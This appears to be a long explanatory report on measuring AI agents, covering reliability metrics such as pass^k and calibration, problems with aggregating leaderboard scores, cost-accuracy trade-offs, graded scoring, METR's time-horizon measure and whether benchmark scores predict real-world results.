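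An agent that always reports 70% confidence and passes 70% of its tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. That requires discrimination, meaning that the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and result, reflects both calibration and discrimination.

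The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. With p as the share of runs that pass a task, it is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task on which the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task it passes half the time contributes 0. Agent A gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 and agent B gets 1. These values assume that p, the true chance of passing, is known. Five runs give only a rough estimate of p, and because the formula squares that estimate, the errors raise the result on average, to about 0.49 for A. Published values based on five runs therefore make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

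Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the other 24, in which earlier research had found errors.

### What changed in 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules. Discrimination, the ability of models to tell their successes from their failures, improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

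Paraphrased instructions still caused failures in many models, especially on GAIA. The new wording kept all the information but imitated a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. Simulated faults did much less damage, but that test was mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but in the published pseudocode the test program retries the call up to three times. By those numbers, only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

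Users may have gained more than the small rise in reliability suggests. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 20.0% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another with 74.7% and 0.64. The weaker agent counts as more consistent because it keeps failing the same tasks. But if these figures come from five runs per task, the weaker agent has about an 11% chance of succeeding twice in a row (pass^2), and the stronger one has about a 63% chance. Most users would call the stronger agent more reliable.

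Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, so this result is consistent with their design, but it means their overall score measures something narrower than its name suggests. Robustness makes up a third of that score, and most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, which left little room for improvement.

### Why safety stays out of the average

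The overall score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. On one of the two benchmarks, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives 0.61, 0.95 and 0.80, which average 0.79. Safety has its own score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the mean because the worst harm is rare, and an average hides rare events. An agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, on 4% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99. So does an agent that does the most serious kind of harm on 1% of tasks, which might mean deleting a customer's records. Averaging that score with three others would make the danger even harder to see. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate requirement, so good results elsewhere can't offset a poor safety result.

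*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies this reasoning to every dimension. It adopts many of the same measures but doesn't combine them, and it recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. That seems safer for deciding whether to use an agent, since steady costs can't make up for broken rules at a bank.

Reliability engineers ask for more than a set of metrics. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is the eventual goal, but reply that nobody can yet list the conditions an agent will meet and that measurement can start before the theory is complete.

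### Three objections

An agent that passed every task would also be perfectly consistent, so developers might try to make agents consistent just by raising accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this would work at 100% accuracy, but point out that agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep replacing solved benchmarks with harder ones. Below 100%, higher accuracy still narrows the range of possible consistency. At 80% accuracy, pass^8 can be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.8, as agents A and B show, and at 95% it must be between 0.66 and 0.95. A company would still want to know where in that range its agent falls.

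Variation is also sometimes useful. Someone who asks for ideas doesn't want the same list every time, and retrying helps only if the attempts differ. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can reweight or drop any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. This is reasonable for the separate metrics, but it weakens the case for an overall score, because the right weights depend on what the agent is used for.

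Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the study used one scaffold per benchmark, which is its most serious limitation. A scaffold can retry a failed call or make the agent check its work before finishing, so some of the measured reliability may come from the scaffold. They plan to repeat the tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### Newer models

The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time remains large in models from the second half of 2026. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at 507 tasks in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and car insurance. They used programs to check the final records and look for unwanted changes.

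| Model | Average of single attempts | All 20 attempts succeed (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on single attempts and by 30 points on pass^20. Opus 5 behaves more like agent B and Kimi-K3 more like agent A, a difference that a leaderboard of average scores would not show. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but can't be relied on to solve them repeatedly.

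Coding tasks show a similar contrast. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra fully solved 15 tasks in all five runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so on nine. Opus fully solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with 36 for Astra. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* recommends Opus to users who can check several attempts and Astra to those who need a single attempt to be right. The second recommendation is doubtful, because 26.6% of Opus runs earned full credit, compared with 23.4% of Astra runs, so Opus is slightly more likely to fully solve an unfamiliar task in one attempt. Astra's consistency is more useful to someone who repeatedly gives it the same kinds of task and has learned which ones it can do.

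## Whether one number can rank agents

The fourth premise of the argument for agent leaderboards is that an average keeps the differences that matter. Suppose one agent passes 90% of a benchmark's coding tasks and 70% of its customer-service tasks, while another passes 78% and 80%. The first agent leads 80 to 79 if the two categories have equal weight, but trails 76.7 to 79.3 if customer service counts double. The order flips once customer service has more than about 55% of the weight, so a lead this small depends on the choice of weights.

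Weighting all tasks equally is also a choice, though few benchmark designers justify it. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) call ranking by the mean score an "unspoken" principle in *Vote'n'Rank*. Even with equal weights, some tasks can affect the ranking more than others. If every agent scores between 70% and 72% on customer service but anywhere from 30% to 90% on coding, the coding tasks decide almost the whole ranking. The top agent stays the same under any weighting only if it scores highest on every task.

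### What an average of scores leaves out

The average can include only what the benchmark measures. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) compares what raises a system's leaderboard rank with what makes it useful to someone, and finds three differences.

Any gain in accuracy can help a user, but it raises a developer's rank only if the system overtakes another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which two simple systems score 78% and 81%, and a large model has the top score of 92%. A small, fast model that scored 85% would suit many people, but its developers would get little recognition.

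Leaderboard rankings also leave out the cost and speed of running a system, so a model can come first and be too expensive or too slow for most users. Nor do they reflect robustness, such as working equally well for different groups of people or on unfamiliar text, unless the test happens to cover it.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that developers built more efficient models even though leaderboards did nothing to encourage it. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and kept 97% of its performance. Since users want different things, no ranking can satisfy all of them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose that leaderboards publish size, speed and energy use and let each user decide how much each measure counts.

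Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from 2022, tests language models on many tasks and reports accuracy, robustness, fairness and other qualities separately, so a reader who cares most about fairness can look at those results. But each quality's result still has to combine performance on many tasks. HELM does this with a win rate, the chance that a model ranks above a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Only the order on each task counts, so a task with widely spread scores can't dominate, but a model's win rate depends on which rivals it is compared with.

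### Diverse tasks make unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks vote on the models. Their example has nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C, and then adds a fourth model, D.

| Number of tasks | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
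| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D joins, A and B tie for first place with 10 wins each in pairwise comparisons with other models, and C has 7. Afterwards B has 19 wins, A has 16 and C has 9. Adding D breaks the tie between A and B, even though the order of A, B and C relative to one another is unchanged on every task. B moves ahead because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six.

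The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem concerns any rule that turns the tasks' rankings into one overall ranking. If the rule has to cope with every possible pattern of rankings, it can't meet all of these conditions:

- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task decides the overall ranking by itself.
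- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B.

Win rates violate the last condition. The theorem does not apply to average scores, because they use more than the order of agents on each task, but they depend on the scale of each task's scores.

Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the stored answers in each task with random ones and searched for the mixture of stored and random answers that changed the overall ranking most. Like random mistakes in an answer key, the replacements shrink the gaps between scores on a task but keep their order, so they have the same effect as giving that task less weight. The experiment therefore shows how far someone could change a ranking by choosing other weights.

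On GLUE, whose tasks rank models in similar ways, the worst mixture of real and random answers reversed the order of 11% of model pairs. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six different tests, it reversed 54%. Across seven benchmarks, the more the tasks differed in how they ranked models, the less stable the overall ranking was, with a correlation of 0.96. In these worst cases, up to 99% of a task's answers could be random. When at least half of the answers were left unchanged, 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still change order.

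If all the tasks in a benchmark rank agents in nearly the same order, the overall ranking changes little with the choice of tasks, but the benchmark adds little to a test of just one of them. The ranking on an agent leaderboard that mixes bug fixing, web browsing and airline bookings depends more on which tasks are included, especially if the leading agents have different strengths.

Combining several qualities, such as accuracy and speed, can go wrong even on a single task. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM's results on MMLU's formal logic questions.

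| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. A majority vote therefore produces a cycle with no winner. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles among accuracy and efficiency measures and found them in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

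They also looked for conditions under which a majority vote works. One is that the models can be ordered along a line, for instance from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks models at one point on the line highest and others lower the further they are from it. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, this held for every MMLU subject. A coherent overall ranking is therefore often possible, but evaluators have to check that the condition holds, and the majority vote still gives every measure the same weight.

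### Accuracy that money can buy

For agents, cost is the most important omission, because spending more is often enough to raise an agent's accuracy. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites the programming system AlphaCode, which went from solving almost none of its problems to solving over 15% with 1,000 attempts at each, and over 30% with a million.

They tested whether something similar explained the success of three elaborate agents on HumanEval. The agents, called LDB, LATS and Reflexion, run the model's code on the example tests that come with each problem. If it fails, they look for the bug, try other approaches or have the model reflect on its mistake before writing new code. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three much simpler methods:

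- **Retry** asks the same model again, up to five times, until its code passes the example tests.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature each time, so that the attempts differ more.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one only after a failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents, with no statistically significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than one version of LDB at less than half the cost. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new agent with these simple methods, so nobody could tell whether reflection and debugging had improved accuracy or whether the extra attempts alone had done so.

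The result comes from short problems with example tests, which make retrying unusually effective. An airline agent has no such tests. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that reflection and planning may help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. On other tasks too, a new agent should have to beat a simple one with the same budget.

Kapoor and colleagues compare agents on a graph of cost against accuracy. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. Suppose agent P passes 60% of tasks at $1 each, Q passes 80% at $5 and R passes 70% at $6. Q is cheaper and more accurate than R, so nobody who cares only about cost and accuracy should choose R. P and Q are both on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on how much a correct result is worth. Q costs $4 more per task than P and passes 20 more tasks per hundred, so each extra success costs $20.

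A mix of agents can also beat a single agent. Sending half of the tasks to P and half to Q gives a 70% pass rate at $3 per task. An agent that passes 65% for $3 is therefore a worse choice than this mix, though neither P nor Q alone beats it on both pass rate and cost. Kapoor and colleagues include such mixtures in the frontier, and GPT-4 without any agent software fell below it on HumanEval.

Developers can reduce cost once they can see it. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. They cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks.

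How to measure an agent's cost depends on the purpose. A researcher testing whether a new design is better needs a measure that stays the same over time, such as the amount of computation, while a buyer needs today's price in dollars. Other measures can mislead buyers about price. Mistral compared its models with others by "active parameters", the parameters a model uses to process each token. Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Llama 2 13B by that measure, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral. Dollar figures need checking too, as the doubled costs on HAL's leaderboard showed.

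### What a pass hides

Most agent benchmarks reduce each attempt to pass or fail, which discards information before any scores are averaged. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that this loss explains much of the saturation on agent leaderboards. They rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and found two separate problems.

Pass or fail is too coarse to separate agents of similar strength. Dong, Zhan and Hu sorted agents into tiers, starting a new tier only when an agent was significantly worse than the best one in the tier above. In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were spread over 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten were within 3.6 points of one another and formed a single tier, with no significant difference between any pair. That single tier isn't certain, because the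 agents split into two tiers 59% of the time when the researchers resampled the tasks. No pair among the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed significantly either. On OSWorld-Verified, two agents stood apart from a tied group.

These ties occurred even though the agents couldn't solve every task. Each of the ten agents on SWE-bench Verified solved 76% to 80% of the tasks, and together they solved 91%. The benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of about 6.3 points four times out of five, but the largest gap between agents next to each other in the ranking was 1.4 points.

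Errors in the tests were also larger than the gaps between neighbouring agents. The stronger tests from *SWE-ABS*, which moved the leading agent to fifth place, rejected 17.7% of the passing fixes of a typical top-30 agent. That share varied between agents by about 2 points, while neighbours were usually 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that the stronger tests reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly level, but deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight. The reshuffling therefore shows that the old order among neighbours was mostly noise, not that the new order is right. The stronger tests did help with rougher distinctions, cutting the group that could not be told apart from the leader from 23 agents to five.

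The other problem is that pass/fail grading gives an agent that does far better than the reference solution the same credit as one that only just matches it. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which there is always room for a better result, and its official scoring follows that of the contests. By that score, its top ten models form three tiers. Dong, Zhan and Hu graded the same runs pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the standard. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests and the ten became one tier, although nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human. Partial credit for runs below the human standard made no difference, because the lost information was about how far runs exceeded it.

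A benchmark developer could respond by raising the standard. When Dong, Zhan and Hu required models to match each contest's winner, the newest models separated into two tiers, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on every contest. A lower standard, tuned to separate the older models, left the newer ones tied. A pass mark separates models that perform near it, so raising it on a fixed set of tasks only changes which models the benchmark can separate.

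### A score with room above the reference

Their alternative is a clipped log-ratio score. Let J be the result, such as a speedup, J_base a baseline that earns nothing and J_ref the result of a strong reference solution. Then

score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

where G is 1 if the work is valid and 0 if it isn't, so a fast program that gives wrong answers earns nothing. With a baseline of 1x and a reference of 2x, a program that runs four times as fast scores log 4 / log 2 = 2. The table compares this with a pass mark at 2x and with a linear score, which gives one point for each further multiple of the original speed.

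| Speedup | Pass or fail | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4x | 0 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 2x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4x | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 16x | 1 | 15 | 3 |

Pass-or-fail scoring gives 2x and 4x results the same score. Linear scoring distinguishes them, but it counts a single 16x result as much as fifteen ordinary successes. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the linear score, compared with 11% of the log-ratio score.

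The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score shouldn't change if someone measures in minutes instead of seconds, so it can depend only on the ratio J / J_base. Improvements should also add up, so that doubling the speed twice earns twice the credit of doubling it once. Logarithms are the only continuous functions that meet both requirements.

The limit of 3 is a convention meant to control weak references. On one task of SWE-fficiency, a benchmark about making real software faster, the expert's version ran only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without a limit, a twofold speedup on that task would score log 2 / log 1.001, or about 693, and outweigh every other task. The limit also means that a 16x program scores no higher than an 8x one. If many runs reach it, Dong, Zhan and Hu advise replacing the reference.

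Graded credit did not help on every benchmark. The table shows how many tiers each method divided the top models into on five benchmarks. "Partial credit" is capped at the reference, and the last column uses the new score.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass or fail | Partial credit | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
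| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's task suite | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | No data above the reference |

On MLE-bench, pass-or-fail scoring already separated the best agents, and a few extreme results made the graded score noisier. The graded score was linear there because some contest scores have no natural zero. On SWE-fficiency, partial credit below the reference worked best, while the benchmark's own continuous score put all the agents in one tier because of how it averages the tasks. Graded scoring seems to help only on benchmarks where many agents already pass, and only the ALE-Bench results clearly support it.

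Many tasks can only be passed or failed. An airline booking, for example, is either right or wrong. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 of the 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold. One asks the agent to speed up a slow database query, and the test checks the running time against a limit, then discards the measurement. Dong, Zhan and Hu found no such tasks in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench.

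When a task measures a quantity such as speed, recording it can reveal differences that pass or fail hides. In a rerun of 13 Terminal-Bench tasks that recorded these quantities for four models, pass or fail could not separate three of the models. On a task about speeding up portfolio calculations, all runs of those three passed, but Claude Opus 5 reached a median speedup of 10.9x and the other two reached 1.3x. The overall ranking was less convincing. With three attempts per task, the graded score separated only one of the three tied pairs, and that difference disappeared when failed runs were left out.

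Dong, Zhan and Hu keep cost out of the score. They tried combining it with quality on ALE-Bench, but the combined score mostly ranked models by how cheap they were. Among the newer models, that score had a correlation of −0.35 with the human contest rating. When they changed the exchange rate between quality and cost from 0.5 to 2, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs swapped places. Quality and cost are both informative when reported separately. Four agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0, but their median costs ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 per run, and the cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token.

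### The case for one number

This would matter less if agents that were good at one thing were usually good at everything, which is partly true of language models. Gordienko and colleagues cite evidence that benchmark results vary along a few dimensions, and sometimes nearly along one. If so, a single number for general ability would predict most of a model's scores, and reasonable changes in the weights would hardly affect the ranking.

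Benchmarks whose scores correlate strongly across many models can still rank the top models differently, though. Almost any benchmark will put models from GPT-2 to the newest systems in nearly the same order, because the differences between generations are so large. But among ten agents within four points of one another, small differences in specialised skill can decide the order. The correlations therefore support using one number to compare generations of models much more than using it to choose the best of several similar agents.

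Several organisations publish such a number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average over a set of benchmarks, so it has the problems of averages. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It jointly estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best explain all known scores. This avoids penalising a model that was tested only on hard benchmarks, and the index can drop saturated benchmarks without breaking the scale. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index is harder to interpret. A ten-point difference has no meaning in terms of work.

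The ECI is useful for measuring how fast models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study in which METR used the index to investigate how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as before (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). No single benchmark could have shown this over the whole period, since most saturate too soon.

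### METR's time horizon

The research group METR measures each model's time horizon, a single number in a familiar unit, time. METR collected software tasks, timed people on them, and had each model attempt them several times. A model's horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts.

To find it, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, then

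ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where α is higher for stronger models and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is 0, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. Take a model with α = 6 and β = 1. Its horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. On tasks half as long it succeeds 73% of the time, and on tasks twice as long 27%. The same curve gives the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, about 25 minutes. A horizon of an hour therefore doesn't mean that someone can hand the model an hour's work and expect to get it back finished.

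GPT-4's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) that it completes half the time, was about four minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to METR, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, so a strong model passes most of the suite and leaves few failures from which to estimate its horizon.

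Details of the analysis can change a model's score. When METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in early 2026, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while older models were affected less.

The straight-line relationship in the formula is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to METR's data on 26 models, so that difficulty could rise faster over some task lengths than over others. The curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. It was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. A small improvement could therefore take a model from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, took a much larger improvement. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. That growth doesn't come from the curve's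 assumptions about time, because the fit doesn't use release dates.

The human times are another weak point. Usually about four engineers attempted a task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the 29% of tasks without a usable measurement, it used an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler redid the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for instance if METR had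 given its harder tasks to better engineers, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test that.

Another LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows how much a different definition can change a model's time horizon. It defines the horizon as the task length at which the model and people have equal success rates. METR's human testers failed so many of the longest tasks that the two success curves barely meet, which produces the absurd figure in the title. If better-paid testers did about twice as well on those tasks, the same method would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes.

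A single time horizon can't describe how agents perform both on tasks a program can check and on tasks it can't. METR added models to its time-horizon chart one by one until Claude Mythos in May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version METR published in November, which has much longer tasks and some whose results a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on checkable tasks continued exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

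Critics also object to how people use the number. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from the ECI with figures from OpenAI and Google on their staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison extrapolates from the ECI to a horizon and from benchmark tasks to office work. METR's measurements require neither step, so the comparison counts against those extrapolations more than against the horizon itself.

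### When one number is enough

One number works for tracking progress over years. The doubling time of METR's horizon stays about the same under changes that shift each horizon by a factor of two, and the ECI can link models that never took the same test. A government or company can use either to check whether agents are improving faster than they were last year, though most of the evidence comes from software.

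A single score is also enough to draw up a shortlist. A 15-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is far larger than chance or errors in the tests would normally produce, so someone who needs a coding agent can ignore the weaker one. The leaderboard should show agents within about six points of each other as tied. If an agent has only one kind of job, such as rebooking flights, its score on that job doesn't need to be weighted against other tasks, but it should still appear alongside the agent's cost.

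A buyer choosing from the shortlist has to decide how much each measure matters for their own use, which a leaderboard can't determine. An airline could first exclude any agent that breaks its refund rules, then compare the rest by pass^k and choose the cheapest one that scores high enough. A software team that tests every fix before using it might start from the same shortlist and choose a different agent that fails more often but costs a fifth as much per attempt.

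## Whether agent scores predict results in real work

The last premise of the argument for agent leaderboards is that the score measures an ability people care about. An airline, for example, wants to know whether an agent that does well on test bookings will also do well with the airline's customers. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts results on new tasks or in use. It is easier to test than construct validity because people can compare a prediction with what happened.

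Evaluators can compare an agent's benchmark score with its results on tasks its developers have not seen, with experts' judgement of its output, or with its measured effect on people's work. The score could predict one of these well and another badly. For instance, an agent might fix unfamiliar bugs as reliably as familiar ones, but write code that no project would accept.

### Rankings on new tasks

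Studies of new tasks often report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. If the top five agents on a public test come 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a hidden one, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8.

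*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) argues that leaderboards should rank agents by how well their results carry over to new tasks. Its most striking evidence is a contest with 149 teams in which the public and hidden rankings had a correlation of −0.13. That figure is correct but comes from only 13 of the teams, according to *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026).

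The contest tested agents that diagnose faults and plan maintenance for industrial equipment such as chillers. Every team used the same model, Llama 3 70B. In one track, teams could change how the agent planned, and in the other, teams could change how it carried out a fixed plan. Entries ran on 11 public scenarios, and each team's best entry then ran on 11 hidden ones about other kinds of equipment.

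| | Planning track | Execution track |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| 95% interval | 0.35 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

A score on 11 scenarios has a standard error of about 15 points. If one agent can solve 60% of such scenarios and another 50%, the weaker one will score higher about a quarter of the time. The real differences between teams were probably small, since they all used the same model. The execution result could therefore be mostly noise. The public leader's fall from 72.7% to 45.5% is a difference of only three scenarios. The contest is weak evidence about leaderboards that compare different models on hundreds of tasks.

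In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues call the execution result only suggestive and say the existing evidence is too thin to confirm their position. They propose three ways to test a ranking. An evaluator could hold back a random part of the benchmark, rank agents on five kinds of task and check whether the order holds on a sixth, or reword the tasks, for example by renaming "Chiller 6" or adding irrelevant details. Rewording is the hardest test, but it can change a task's meaning. One of their examples replaces "last week" with "two weeks ago to one week ago", which some people would read as a different week.

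They expect correlations below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests, and promise to publish their position as refuted if their conditions fail. They also sketch a score for ranking individual agents:

PV = α × average score − β × variation in rank across the tests − γ × spread of scores across tasks

Patel and colleagues have not yet set the weights α, β and γ, and the last term could penalize the better of two agents. It measures spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If every task is pass or fail, that range is 1 for an agent that passes 70% of tasks and 0 for one that passes 20%, so only the better agent would lose points. All three tests also use only benchmark data, and the paper has no data on how agents perform in real plants, such as how often operators override them.

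Other evidence is more favorable to rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tried to predict results on eight agent benchmarks from a selection of their tasks. The best selection methods put at least 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less accurate. On Online Mind2Web, they could be worse than giving every agent the average score, even though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. This resembles the ImageNet result, where the order held even though the scores changed, but it's an easier test, because the selected tasks came from the same benchmark as the results being predicted.

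Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives seven models' scores on both an old version of Terminal-Bench and a much more difficult new one.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

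The rankings on the old and new versions of the benchmark have a correlation of 0.71. The old version correctly ranked SWE-1.7 last, but it ranked SWE-2 first, although SWE-2 trails GPT-6 Astra by 30 points on the new version. Only 4.5 points separated the top six models on the old version, so their order meant little. Nobody could have predicted from scores of 92.8% and 89.9% that the lower-scoring model would do twice as well as the other on harder tasks.

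### What maintainers would accept

New tasks with the same kind of grader can't reveal what the grader overlooks. An obvious judge of code is the project's maintainer, who decides whether to merge a change. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and considered none ready to merge.

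All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a task. The agent had done only part of the work each task required, which a pass-or-fail score can't represent.

METR's staff were not the projects' maintainers, so METR (2026) recruited four maintainers for a larger study. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks; 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which changes came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all 47.

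METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 points below the SWE-bench scores, compared with 35 points before it. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for noise in the reviews. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good code from agents as often as good code from people, which nobody has checked.

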